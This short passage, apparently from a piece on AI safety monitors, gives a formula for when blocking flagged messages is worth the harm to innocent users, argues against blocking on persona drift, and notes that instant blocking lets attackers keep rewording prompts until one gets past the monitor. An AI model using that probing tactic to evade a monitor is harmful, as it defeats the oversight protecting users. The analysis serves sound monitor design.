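Blocking every flagged message makes sense only if the harm it prevents outweighs the harm it does to innocent users. Let p be the share of alarms that are right, H the harm from letting an attack through and C the cost of blocking a harmless message. Blocking is worthwhile when

p × H > (1 − p) × C

If 15 per cent of alarms are right, refusing on an alarm alone is justified only when an attack would do at least 5.7 times as much harm as a wrongly blocked message. If 0.4 per cent are right, the attack must do at least 249 times as much harm, which could still be true for some dangerous requests. But a second check does far less harm than a wrongly blocked message, so the service can usually confirm an alarm before it refuses.

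Blocking is an even worse response to persona drift, because the drift may be harmless. Ending a conversation with a grieving user, for instance, could hurt the person the monitor is meant to protect. Immediate blocking also helps attackers, who can keep changing a prompt and see right away which versions get past the monitor.
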